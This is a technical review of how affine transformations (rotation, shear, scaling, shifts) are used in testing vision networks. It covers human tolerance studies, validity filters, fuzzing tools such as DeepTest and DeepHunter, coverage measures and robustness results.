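For programs that locate a person's joints, the correct answer changes with the picture. A person squeezed to 60% of their width is still a person, but the elbow is in a new place, and mirroring the picture turns a left wrist into a right one. The tests in *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) include rotations of 5, 10, 15 and 25 degrees and stretches by factors from 0.6 to 1.4. These stretches are strong, since squeezing a flat surface to 0.6 in one direction has the same effect as looking at it from 53 degrees off the perpendicular.

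### How much rotation can people cope with?

People are not fully invariant to rotation. The physicist Ernst Mach pointed out in the nineteenth century that a square standing on one corner looks like a diamond. Most people would give it a different name, even though its sides and angles are the same. In *Orientation and Form* (1973), the psychologist Irvin Rock found that people often failed to recognise an unfamiliar figure if he turned it by 90 degrees without telling them. They did much better when the figure stayed upright and they tilted their heads instead. Rock concluded that how a figure looks depends on which part the viewer takes to be the top.

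Rotation does less to stop people recognizing familiar objects, but it still slows them down. In *The Time to Name Disoriented Natural Objects* (1985), Pierre Jolicoeur showed people line drawings at different angles and measured how long they took to name them. Naming took longer the further a drawing was from upright, up to about 120 degrees. The effect shrank with practice, but only for the drawings people had practised on. Whether a rotated picture keeps its label may therefore depend on how long the viewer can look at it.

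*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases a testable requirement on how much change to an image people can tolerate. In its experiments, about 2,000 people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each, followed by visual noise, and said whether each picture showed a car. No one saw two versions of the same photograph. For each of eight types of change, the team made 1,000 altered pictures from ImageNet and had five people judge each one.

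The same increase in brightness can ruin a pale photograph and improve a dark one, so Hu and colleagues measured the size of a change by its visible effect. Their measure is 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information remains in the altered copy. They set the measure to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. They sorted the pictures by this measure, divided them into intervals and looked for the point at which human performance became significantly worse.

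People's accuracy and their consistency with their answers on the original pictures can give very different bounds. For changes of contrast, accuracy held up to 0.77 on the scale, but consistency only up to 0.28. One possible reason is that some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, which offset errors in the other direction. The bounds also depend on the pictures. People tolerated artificial frost up to 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but only up to 0.61 on CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 by 32 pixels.

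None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, needed an accuracy of 99.53% on noisy ImageNet pictures and reached 99.08%. A standard network for CIFAR-10 fell further short, reaching 93.59% on pictures damaged by JPEG compression when it needed 99.52%.

We can't use these bounds for affine tests. All eight changes affect colour, light or sharpness, and VIF is only suitable for changes that amount to local weakening of the signal plus noise. It would score a shifted picture as badly damaged. "Car or not" is also an easy question, and people who had to tell a husky from a wolf would probably tolerate less distortion. The experiment's design still works well for affine tests, though. For rotation, a tester can sort the pictures by angle and find the angle at which people start to make mistakes.

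### Why pixel distance fails

It would take much less work to have a computer compare each altered picture with the original and reject those that differ too much. A common measure of the difference is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. When Yuan and colleagues compared testing tools, they ran DeepTest with a check of this kind, which kept only pictures with an error below 1,000.

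A limit on mean squared error can reject a transformed picture that keeps its correct label and accept one that doesn't. Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel black and white squares by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The mean squared error is 255² = 65,025, the largest possible value, but the picture still shows a checkerboard. Now suppose a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels shows a bird that covers 400 pixels and is 100 brightness levels darker than the sky behind it. Painting over the bird with sky gives an error of 400 × 100²/50,176, or about 80. A limit of 1,000 would therefore reject the shifted checkerboard and accept the picture with no bird.

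The DeepWalk paper has a similar example with a handwritten 1. One altered copy has lost most of the stroke, and another shows the whole digit, rotated and resized. The first differs from the original in fewer pixels, but only the second is still a 1. Yuan and colleagues suggest thinking of the digit as a line segment with a length and an angle, and limiting those two numbers instead of the pixel values. A tester does essentially this by restricting rotation and scaling.

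A tester could also undo the transformation and compare the result with the original picture. Yuan and colleagues undo rotations for a different purpose, to check whether a network relied on the same parts of the picture before and after the rotation. As a validity check, this would detect blur and missing corners, but it could not detect a 6 that has become a 9, because turning the 9 back gives the original 6.

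### How testers set and check their bounds

Many bounds come from trial and error. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles*, describe the routine in unusual detail. They start with a deliberately wide range for a transformation, apply random values from it to a sample of pictures and look at the results. If some pictures have lost their meaning or differ too much from the originals, they narrow the range and repeat, until they have a lower and an upper bound. This is quick and will catch gross errors, but the judges know what each picture is supposed to show, which makes the picture easier to recognise.

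Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people who had not made the pictures to judge them. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the program's labels, even if the picture looks unrealistic or its original label no longer applies. The upside-down 6 is valid because people can see that it is a 9, but a test that still uses 6 as the correct label is wrong.

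The researchers examined five tools that generate test pictures by altering pixels, using generative models or editing the outlines of digits. None used affine transformations. Each tool produced 100 pictures that a network misclassified for each of two digit collections, one handwritten and one photographed from house numbers. Four of the tools also produced 20 pictures each for ImageNet. The starting label was always "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. A total of 220 people took part in judging the pictures. Two people judged each picture, and the researchers discarded any picture they disagreed on.

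The house numbers gave the worst results, with only 38% of the valid pictures keeping their label on average. People accepted 90% of the pictures made by Sinvad, one of the tools based on a generative model, as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. So more than 90% of the apparent failures it found on valid pictures were not evidence of a fault. On ImageNet, at least 83% of the valid pictures kept their label for every tool.

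Even if a transformation destroys the label in only a few pictures, those pictures can cause a large share of the failures in a test. Suppose that a rotation destroys the label in 10 of 1,000 pictures, that the network's answer changes on all 10, and that it also gets 5% of the other 990 wrong. There are then about 60 apparent failures, and one in six is false. If a better network gets only 1% of the 990 wrong, there are about 20 apparent failures, and half of them are false. Testers therefore have to check the pictures more carefully when the network is more accurate.

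*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a comparable measurement for language models. Researchers examined 967 violations of metamorphic relations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that didn't preserve what it was supposed to.

Recent studies of generated pictures report widely varying rates:

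- The testing tool in *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language and image models to alter photographs. In a sample of 300 altered ImageNet pictures, 299 kept their label. For pedestrians in driving scenes the rate was 84.6%, but this rests on only 13 usable answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%.
- In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two people judged handwritten digits without knowing how a program had made them. They accepted 11 of 25 when the generator ran freely. The share rose to 80% when the researchers kept it closer to its typical output.
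- In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), raters can also answer "unsure". The share of such answers serves as a separate score for ambiguity, which a plain yes-or-no question would hide.

These rates don't apply to rotation or shear, but they show that researchers need to measure whether a transformation is semantics-preserving, because even within one study it may preserve the label for only some kinds of object. De Silva and colleagues write that after a semantics-preserving augmentation "any deviation constitutes a detectable fault", which is correct once someone has checked the range over which the label stays correct.

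Automatic validators are meant to spare people the work of checking pictures. Riccio and Tonella tested two of them, both based on a network that learns to compress the training pictures into a few numbers and rebuild them. The network rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly, so the validators treat a large error as a sign that the picture is invalid. They agreed with people 78% of the time. They did worst when a picture was unfamiliar but recognisable, or the reverse. For handwritten digits altered by the tool DeepXplore, people accepted 81% but both validators accepted only 35%, because the background was no longer perfectly black. On ImageNet the validators accepted every picture, including some that people saw as incoherent patches.

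Affine tests are likely to cause both kinds of error. A slightly rotated photograph with black wedges in its corners is easy to recognise but unlike any training picture. A 6 rotated into a 9 looks just like a training picture, but its original label is now wrong.

In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) use 13 measures of the difference between a picture and its altered copy to train a simple classifier to predict whether people would consider the copy valid. The classifier decides the cases it is confident about, a person decides some of the others, and the classifier is then retrained with the new answers. Its average accuracy was 97% on photographs of power-grid equipment in simulated bad weather and on the pictures from Hu and colleagues' study. The researchers warn that a threshold on a single measure may not carry over from one collection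 of pictures to another. Nine of their 13 measures work directly on pixel values, so the classifier would need new examples before anyone relied on it for shifts and rotations.

Even recent detectors make many mistakes. For *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026), seven people looked at 699 generated pictures and said whether they saw the original object, the object the model had named, both or neither. An automatic detector agreed with them on 521 pictures, or 75%. It rejected 99 pictures that contained the original object and passed 79 that did not.

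### Validity and diversity in DeepWalk

In the DeepWalk paper, Yuan and colleagues describe the trade-off between safe and varied tests mathematically. They assume that the real pictures of a class occupy a manifold, a thin, connected region in the space of all possible pictures. The validity of a set of tests, α, is the share of the tests that fall inside the regions of real pictures. Their diversity, β, is the share of real pictures that lie in the area the tests cover. If 90 of 100 altered dog pictures still look like real photographs, α is 0.9. If those 90 resemble only photographs of standing dogs, which make up 30% of real dog photographs, β is 0.3.

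The two limit each other when a single generative model has to cover many classes. The model's output changes smoothly, so on the way from dogs to cars it has to pass through pictures that show neither. The paper gives the bound

α ≤ exp(−(D/2L) × √(2 log(Kβ)))

where K is the number of classes, D is the smallest distance between two of their regions, and L limits how fast the output can change. If D/2L is 1 and the tests cover everything, α can be at most 12% for 10 classes and 2.4% for 1,000. DeepWalk avoids this by treating each class separately. The bound is no obstacle to affine mutations either, because each of them starts from one real photograph.

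However, the formal definition of validity doesn't require a picture to keep its original label. A test is valid if it falls inside the region of any class, so a 6 that has become a 9 counts as fully valid. No one can observe these regions directly, so DeepWalk approximates them with the same kind of generative model that it uses to make its pictures.

Yuan and colleagues also report that between 41% and 77% of the pictures from four earlier tools were invalid, with DeepTest at the lower end. They counted a picture as invalid if any pixel value fell outside the range from 0 to 255, so these figures aren't strong evidence that older mutations destroy meaning. Ordinary image software clips such values when it saves the picture. Rotation with bilinear interpolation can't produce them, since an average of values within the range is also within it. Added noise and changes of brightness or contrast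 are the likely sources. The invalid pictures do distort test results. Removing them reduced the number of faults that DeepTest found in one network from 1,020 to 697.

The researchers also found many of DeepTest's repeatedly transformed pictures barely recognisable. Retraining a ResNet50 on the DeepTest pictures it had misclassified lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.15% to 72.16%. Retraining it on misclassified pictures from DeepHunter, which allows only one affine transformation per picture, raised its accuracy from 76.15% to 78.86%. This fits the idea that the network learned from DeepTest labels that were no longer correct. The evidence is indirect, though, because both tools also use other kinds of mutation, and no one asked a panel of people what the pictures showed.

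### Choosing a range

A tester can combine these findings into a procedure that takes a few days and a modest number of volunteers. The example is rotation, but the same steps work for shear, scaling and shifts.

1. Write down what the correct output should be after the change. If it stays the same, test for invariance. If it changes in a known way, as with joints or steering angles, compute the new answer. If nobody can say what it should be, leave the transformation out.

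2. Look for classes that the transformation can turn into one another, such as 6 and 9, and give them a narrower range or exclude them.

3. Find out what the program will meet in use. A phone app has to cope with pictures turned by 90 degrees, while a fixed security camera may never tilt by more than 3.

4. Make test pictures at regular steps, say every 10 degrees from 0 to 90, with the same interpolation and the same treatment of empty corners as in the real tests.

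5. Show them to people who haven't seen the originals, and show each person only one version of a photograph. Offer the likely labels together with "something else" and "unsure". Fix the viewing time and report it, since a person with unlimited time will tolerate more.

6. For each class, find the largest angle at which people do about as well as on the unrotated pictures. The number of pictures limits how sure the tester can be. If people recognise all of 300 randomly chosen pictures, the true share of lost labels is probably below 1%. If they recognise all of 30, it could still be 10%.

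7. After running the tests, have people look at a random sample of the failures, because the spoiled pictures will be concentrated there. Report the share that were real faults along with the failure rate.

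## How do testing tools use affine mutations?

Testing tools apply affine mutations as part of a search. A tool alters a seed image, runs the network on the result, keeps the altered images that seem useful and alters those again, often thousands of times. The best-known tools use nearly the same shifts, rotations, scalings and shears. They differ in how strong they make each change, how many changes they stack on one image and what they count as a failure. These choices affect the number of reported faults so much that comparing totals from two tools is of little use.

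### Searching for new neuron activity

Engineers often test ordinary software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. If an altered input makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, a good fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further. This way of choosing inputs doesn't work for a neural network, because the network runs essentially the same code on every picture.

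DeepTest tracks the network's neurons instead. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number or, in a convolutional layer, the grid of numbers from one filter. Tian and colleagues average each grid into one number, then count a neuron as active if its output, scaled against the rest of its layer, is above 0.2. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test picture has activated. If the first picture activates 250 of a network's 1,000 neurons and the next activates 30 new ones, coverage rises from 25% to 28%.

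The team tested three steering networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a competition held by the online school Udacity. Rambo combines three convolutional networks and takes the differences among three consecutive frames as input. Chauffeur has a convolutional network followed by a second network with a memory of 100 frames. Epoch is a single convolutional network that takes one frame at a time.

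DeepTest's search works on a stack of pictures, which at the start holds the seed images:

1. Take the top picture off the stack.
2. Apply two transformations to it in a row, each with a random strength from its range.
3. If the new picture raises coverage, save it as a test and put it on the stack. Also put both transformations in a queue, so that the search soon tries them on the same picture again.
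4. If coverage doesn't rise, count a failed attempt. After too many failed attempts, go back to step 1.

The search needs far fewer pictures than applying every transformation to every seed image. The team first applied seven transformations, at ten settings each, to 100 seed images. Together, the resulting 7,000 pictures activated 75% of the neurons in Chauffeur's convolutional part, compared with 46% for the seeds alone. The search reached 88% with 254 pictures.

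Geometric changes were good at activating new neurons. In Epoch, shearing a picture raised the number of active neurons by a median of 398%, more than any other transformation, while blurring raised it by 21%. The evidence is mixed on whether new neuron activity means new behaviour. Neuron coverage rose with the steering angle in Epoch (a correlation of 0.78), but the correlation was about −0.1 in the other two networks.

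The search also has a geometric problem. Each generation adds two more transformations, and both can be of the same kind. All of DeepTest's rotations go in the same direction, so three generations with two 30-degree rotations each would turn the road upside down.

### DeepTest's pass mark

The table shows the settings the team tried for each affine transformation and the errors they reported for each network when applying one transformation at a time.

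| Transformation | Settings | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10 to 100 pixels along both axes | 21 | 35 | none |
| Rotation | 3 to 30 degrees | none | 13 | none |
| Scaling | 1.5 to 6 times | none | 10 | none |
| Shear | −0.1 to −1.0 | none | none | 23 |

The upper ends of these ranges are extreme. In a 640 by 480 pixel frame, a shift of 100 pixels along both axes pushes a third of the scene out of view. A sixfold zoom in a fixed frame leaves 1/36 of the scene, less than 3%. The printed matrix scales from the origin, which OpenCV places in the top left corner, so the visible part would probably be sky, and nobody could steer by it.

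The networks may never have received such a picture. If the software enlarged the whole photograph and a network's preparation step then shrank it back to the usual size, the picture would have barely changed. The coverage figures for Chauffeur fit this explanation, since scaling raised the number of active neurons by less than 1% and rotation raised it by 134%. In Epoch, however, scaling raised it by 93%.

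What counts as an error depends on a formula. An altered picture passes if

(θ − θ')² ≤ λ × MSE

where θ is the human driver's angle for the original picture, θ' is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures. The tester chooses λ. This is sensible in principle, because a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles, and a test that demanded exact agreement would raise endless false alarms.

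A less accurate network gets an easier test. The steering scale runs from −1 to 1, which represents 25 degrees to either side. Epoch's mean squared error was 0.10, so with λ = 5 its squared error could be as high as 0.5. If the published errors are on the same scale, Epoch could steer almost 18 degrees away from the human driver and still pass. For Rambo, with an error of 0.05, the limit would be 12.5 degrees.

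The choice of λ also largely determines the number of errors. For single transformations, including changes in blur, brightness and contrast, the three networks together made 23,391 errors at λ = 1, compared with 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10.

Tian and colleagues knew that a large rotation can change the correct steering angle, so they dropped every setting that changed a network's mean squared error by more than 0.03. This filter removes settings that make the original label wrong, but also settings on which the network steers badly. If a 12-degree rotation made Rambo steer wrongly on every picture, its average error would jump, the filter would discard the setting, and the table would show no rotation errors. The entries marked "none" may therefore mean either that a network steered well or that it steered so badly that the filter removed the results.

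For Epoch, every counted error adds at least 0.5 to the sum of squared errors, while an average picture adds 0.10. If the other pictures are no worse than before, Epoch can fail on at most 7.5% of the pictures before the average rises by 0.03. Under this limit, DeepTest could not have reported a setting at which Epoch failed on a fifth of all pictures, even if the failures were real.

The team checked the reported errors by hand and judged 27 of the 330 (8%) to be false alarms. They break this count down by network but not by transformation, so the false-alarm rates for rotation and shear are unknown. One false alarm they show came from shifting the image 50 pixels along both axes. They found 46 false alarms among the 820 errors from the combined search, which had no such filter. Affine transformations used alone produced only 102 of DeepTest's 6,339 reported errors. Artificial fog produced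 4,448, nearly all in Rambo.

### Limiting each picture to one affine change

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) deals with the stacking problem by allowing only one affine change between a seed image and any image descended from it. Changes to contrast, brightness, blur and noise can be repeated, within a limit on how much the pixels change. If fewer than a fraction α of the pixels have changed, they may differ by any amount. Otherwise, every pixel value must differ by less than β × 255.

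The paper does not set values for α and β, but a later experiment used 0.2 and 0.4. With these values, up to 204 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 image can change by any amount. If more pixels change, each change must stay below 102 brightness levels.

Consider a small photograph of a ship:

1. DeepHunter picks brightness and adds 30 to every value. More than 204 pixels have changed, but 30 is below 102, so the picture passes.
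2. It then picks a rotation of 8 degrees. It rotates the brightened picture and also the original, and the rotated original becomes the new reference. Because both pictures have turned in the same way, they still differ by about 30.
3. From now on, only pixel changes are possible. DeepHunter picks contrast and multiplies every value by 1.5. A pixel that has a value of 150 in the reference is at 180 after the brightening and would now reach 255, the maximum. The difference is 105, so DeepHunter rejects this change.
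4. It tries again with a slight blur, which passes.

The network labels each new picture. If the label is wrong, DeepHunter records a failure and stops altering that picture. If the label is right, the picture joins a batch, which stays in the pool if it raises coverage. DeepHunter gives more attempts to pictures with more of their pixel allowance left. After step 1, the ship picture has used 30 of its 102 levels, so it has about 70% left.

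Step 2 has to update the reference because comparing a rotated picture with an upright one would mostly measure the rotation. The printed pseudocode is slightly wrong here, since it runs the check before updating the reference, but according to the text the two pictures must correspond pixel by pixel.

The limit on pixel changes doesn't test whether the rotation was acceptable. Xie and colleagues assume it was because the parameters were "conservative", and the 2018 paper has no experiment in which people judged the pictures. One of its results suggests that single changes were mild. When neuron coverage guided the search on ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, the search stopped finding new coverage after 24 batches. From then on it could only make single changes to pictures already in the pool. The paper reports failures in thousands, and the number for this search rounds to zero.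 Under five other coverage measures, the search kept finding new coverage and produced 6,100 to 7,900 failures. Most of those probably needed several successive changes, of which at most one was affine.

Ben Braiek and Khomh took the same precaution in DeepEvolution, which uses a different kind of search. It searches over lists of numbers, with one value for each parameter, such as an angle or a brightness factor. Seven optimisation methods, several of which imitate animals such as bats, cuckoos or whales, adjust these lists over ten rounds. For each list, the tool applies all the pixel changes in sequence and saves the result. It then makes four more pictures from that result, one shifted, one scaled, one sheared and one rotated. A list scores 1 point for every neuron that no earlier test had activated, plus 0.1 points for every neuron that the original picture had not activated.

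DeepEvolution also rejects pictures that score too low on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and fine structure of each small patch with those of the patch at the same position in the original. SSIM works well for the pixel changes, but a shifted picture scores lower because its patches no longer line up with the original's.

### When a pixel limit meets a rotation

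The fuzzer in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* uses DeepHunter's pixel limit, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, but not its rule about affine changes. Its mutations are translation, scaling, rotation, contrast, brightness, blur and restyling. Every accepted picture goes back into the pool, so the fuzzer can rotate a picture it has already rotated. If it starts with 1,000 seeds, accepts 10,000 new pictures and picks at random from the whole pool, the new pictures will have gone through 2.6 changes on average.

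The printed algorithm also compares each new picture directly with the one it came from, with no moving reference. This makes little sense for a rotation. Rotating a daylight photograph by 10 degrees changes nearly every pixel, which exceeds the 20% allowance, so no value may change by 102 levels or more. But the rotation leaves the corners of the frame empty. If the software fills them with black, a single corner pixel that had a brightness of 102 or more makes the fuzzer reject the picture, although anyone could still recognise it.

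The rule, like a limit on mean squared error, can accept a picture that no longer shows its subject. Suppose a small dark aeroplane covers 90 pixels of an otherwise white 32-by-32-pixel picture, and the software fills gaps by repeating the edge. Shifting the aeroplane out of the frame changes only those 90 pixels, well within the limit of 204.

Each picture is compared with its parent, so small changes can also add up. Two successive brightness increases of 90 each pass, but together they turn a mid-grey road pure white.

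If the released program moves the reference as DeepHunter does, most of these problems disappear. The filter as printed would remove nearly all rotations of ordinary photographs and keep rotations of plain or dark ones. The paper lists affine changes as its test of shape bias, but it doesn't break its failures down by transformation, so we can't tell how many came from affine changes.

### Does coverage find more faults?

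*Revisiting Neuron Coverage* proposes a measure called neural coverage (NLC) to guide the search. NLC uses covariance, which is large and positive when two neurons' outputs tend to rise together, and large and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its output is spread. For a layer with m neurons, NLC averages the absolute values of all m² covariances, then adds up these averages across layers. A set of tests scores high if it makes the neurons' outputs vary a lot.

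In the experiment, the fuzzer started from 1,000 seed images. In each round it picked an image and tried up to 50 random mutations, until one met the pixel limit and raised coverage. It stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours. The fuzzer tested ResNet50, trained on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Each cell gives the number of failures and the number of images produced.

| Guide for the search | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
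|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 4,730 of 10,000 (47%) | 6,448 of 10,000 (64%) |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 (59%) | 3,309 of 4,157 (80%) |
| Cluster-based coverage | 37 of 52 (71%) | 7,902 of 10,000 (79%) |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 (87%) | 9,975 of 10,000 (over 99%) |

NLC clearly did best, but the random search is a poor baseline because it accepted the first mutation it tried, without applying the coverage check or the pixel limit. The two searches may also have produced different shares of rotated pictures. Every guided search that produced pictures had a higher failure rate than the random one, even those whose guides the paper considers weak. This suggests that part of NLC's lead comes from the filtering and selection that all the guided searches shared. A better baseline would apply the same pixel limit and then keep pictures at random.

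The pictures from the NLC search also scored better than the random ones on two automatic measures of naturalness. Both compare the overall statistics of a collection of pictures, so neither would detect that a particular 6 has become a 9.

DeepEvolution's results give another reason to doubt that coverage shows how thoroughly a set of tests has examined a network. Starting from 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, its bat and cuckoo searches reached almost the same neuron coverage, 96.0% and 96.8%. But the bat search found 317 failures, while the cuckoo search found 1,533, almost five times as many.

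Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC isn't really a coverage measure, because adding a test can lower it. For example, if two pictures give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more pictures with the outputs 5 and −5 lower the variance to 62.5, although the network has been tested more.

The 2023 paper deals with this by ignoring any picture that would lower the value, but then the order of the tests matters. In the same example, starting with 5 and −5 gives 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises this to 62.5. Starting with 10 and −10 gives 100, and the other two pictures are ignored because they would lower it. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. NLC also has no maximum,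 so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

These objections are serious for anyone who uses NLC to measure how complete a test was. They matter less for a fuzzer, which only needs a rough guide to which pictures to keep. Kim and colleagues accept this. They call the fuzzing experiment "properly-designed" and don't dispute its fault counts.

They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the NLC value in every network they examined, which may help to explain those counts. In a classifier, this layer normally produces the scores for the labels, so a search that rewards unusual values there is already close to a search for wrong answers. NLC's designers meant it to capture how neurons interact in every layer, but if this explanation is right, it guides the search well for a different reason.

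Kim and colleagues also question how the 2023 paper compared NLC with other measures, because it assumed certain rankings of test sets. For example, it assumed that an ordinary test set should score higher than pictures with adversarial noise too weak to change the network's answers. Kim and colleagues planted faults in 101 copies of a network and found that the ordinary test set exposed 44 of the faulty copies and the noisy pictures 46. This weakens the case for the assumed ranking but doesn't establish the opposite one, because the difference is tiny and they seem to have added noise to the whole test set, whereas the 2023 paper used only 1,000 noisy pictures.

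Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs fill. They admit this would not solve the problem of test order. It would also need many pictures, because the determinant is zero unless there are more pictures than neurons in the layer.

### Many failures from few transformations

All these tools count failing pictures. *See the Forest, not Trees* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2024) shows why this count can mislead. If a network fails on a photograph rotated by 10 degrees, it will probably also fail at 10.1 degrees, 10.2 degrees and so on, so a tester can keep collecting failures without learning anything new.

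To test this, they ran searches on eight networks with between 10 and 1,000 transformations available, every one of which could make the network fail. Each run started from 500 seed images and made 5,000 mutations. The number of failures never grew with the number of transformations, as it should have if it reflected how much of a network's weakness the search had explored. In searches that mutated pictures repeatedly, failures fell at first and then levelled off as more transformations were available. When the tool only chose which finished pictures to run, the number of transformations made no difference. A search for failures therefore tends to stay with the few transformations that produced them early on.

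Yuan, Wang and Su propose counting the transformations that make a network fail, rather than the pictures it fails on. Rotation, for example, counts as one fault however many rotated pictures cause a failure. The search then favours transformations that haven't yet caused a failure, and it finds all the harmful ones fairly quickly.

However, this count is too coarse for affine testing. Translation, reflection, scaling, rotation and shear all caused failures in all eight networks, so every network has the same five faults. A network that fails after a 3-degree rotation scores the same as one that fails only after 90 degrees. A more useful report would give the smallest angle or shift that makes each network fail, and the share of pictures affected.

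Testers often try to repair a network by fine-tuning it on the pictures it got wrong, which means training it a little more with the correct labels. When Yuan, Wang and Su did this with all the failures from their tests, all eight networks became more fragile to about 30% of the transformations. They attribute this to fine-tuning minimising the average error over all the failing pictures. If 900 of them are restyled and 10 are sheared, the sheared ones have almost no influence, and the network can become worse at shear while its average improves. About half of the transformations also pulled the network in conflicting directions. In their experiments, computing the error separately for each transformation made the networks more resistant to all of them.

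About 600 transformations became more harmful after fine-tuning on failures, but nearly all of them must have come from generative models, so this result does not show that fine-tuning makes networks worse at rotation. Of the 1,988 transformations the study used for each network, 1,944 came from generative models and made changes such as opening an animal's mouth or turning its head. Only five were geometric.

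### Asking an image generator for a rotation

Generative models can make changes that no matrix can, such as putting clothes on a dog. If they could also make simple changes, a tester could write every mutation as a sentence. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with the instruction "Rotate the image 180 degrees."

The researchers tested four systems. In three of them, a language model that can read pictures (GPT-4V, LLaVA or CogVLM) described what the altered picture would look like, and the image generator Stable Diffusion produced it from the description and the seed image. The fourth, InstP2P, was a version of Stable Diffusion trained to follow editing instructions directly. They hired 20 doctoral students to score the results from 0 to 5, with two students for each kind of mutation and 50 seed images.

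| Method | Followed the instruction | Looked like a valid picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4V with Stable Diffusion | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| LLaVA with Stable Diffusion | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| CogVLM with Stable Diffusion | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| InstP2P | 0.0 | 0.9 |

None of the systems could turn a picture upside down. Three of them usually produced a good-looking picture that was still the right way up. The network would label it correctly, and the tester would wrongly record that the network had passed a rotation test. A check for realism wouldn't catch this error. These three systems also changed other things in the picture, scoring only 3.5 to 3.7 for leaving the rest of it alone, so a failure might have nothing to do with rotation.

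A likely reason is that a description in words doesn't specify where each pixel should go. The systems did almost as badly at raising the contrast, which also has an exact formula. They scored between 0.6 and 1.2, while ordinary code scored 4.9. They were much better at changes that are easy to describe. InstP2P scored 4.2 for putting glasses on a dog, and LLaVA with Stable Diffusion scored 4.3 for adding snow to street scenes, slightly above the older specialised method.

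The scores are for the models available at the time, and the study tested only a half turn, not small rotations, shifts or shears. But even a generator that rotated pictures reliably would add little, because a few lines of code can already rotate a picture by an exact angle. Wang and colleagues recommend using each method for what it does well. For example, a generator can put the dog in a library, and ordinary code can then rotate the picture by 10 degrees.

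## How often do affine mutations change a model's answer?

A single modest shift, rotation or resizing changes the answer of a typical model from 2022 to 2025 in roughly 2% to 16% of tries. If a tester tries many of these transformations on each picture and counts the picture as failed when any one changes the answer, the failure rate can reach a third. Both figures can describe the same model, so either is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run.

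### One try or many

The simplest protocol applies one random transformation to each picture and counts the changed answers. A second runs every picture through a grid of settings, such as every 5 degrees from −30 to 30, and averages the results to get a steadier figure. A third tests k transformations of each picture and keeps only the worst result. A model's worst-case accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly under all k transformations.

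Suppose each try has a 5% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others. The answer then stays the same through all ten tries with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the failure rate under the worst-of-ten protocol is about 40%. With a hundred tries, it would be more than 99%.

In practice, tries on the same picture are not independent, because some photographs are so clear that no small change affects the answer, while others leave two answers nearly tied. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Same Answer, Different Representations* using vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, multiple-choice questions on 3,500 pictures at a time and altered each picture in several ways.

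| Transformation | Tries per picture | Changed answers per try | Pictures with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Scaling | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Scaling, padded to the old size | 2 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Rotation | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% |

If the failures had been independent, eight shifts at 6.2% each would have affected 40% of the pictures. They affected 16.8%, because the failures were concentrated on the same pictures. Translation did less harm per try than scaling, but it looks twice as harmful in the last column because it had eight tries instead of one.

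Some changed answers are corrections. In the same experiment, shifting the picture turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, out of 27,944 tries, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Rotation lowered it by 1.8 points. A tester who looks only at accuracy will miss most of this instability, but counting every change as a mistake will overestimate the harm.

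Merlo and colleagues rotated each picture until the network got it wrong, then studied only those failures. This method works for collecting failures, but it can't show how common they are.

### The grid of 775 transformations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) made the best-known early measurements in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They tested convolutional networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and the larger ones of ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size in each direction, and filled the gaps with black. Their grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts gave 775 combinations for each picture.

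| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random shift and rotation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of the full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Worst of the grid, shifts only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Worst of the grid, rotations only | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |

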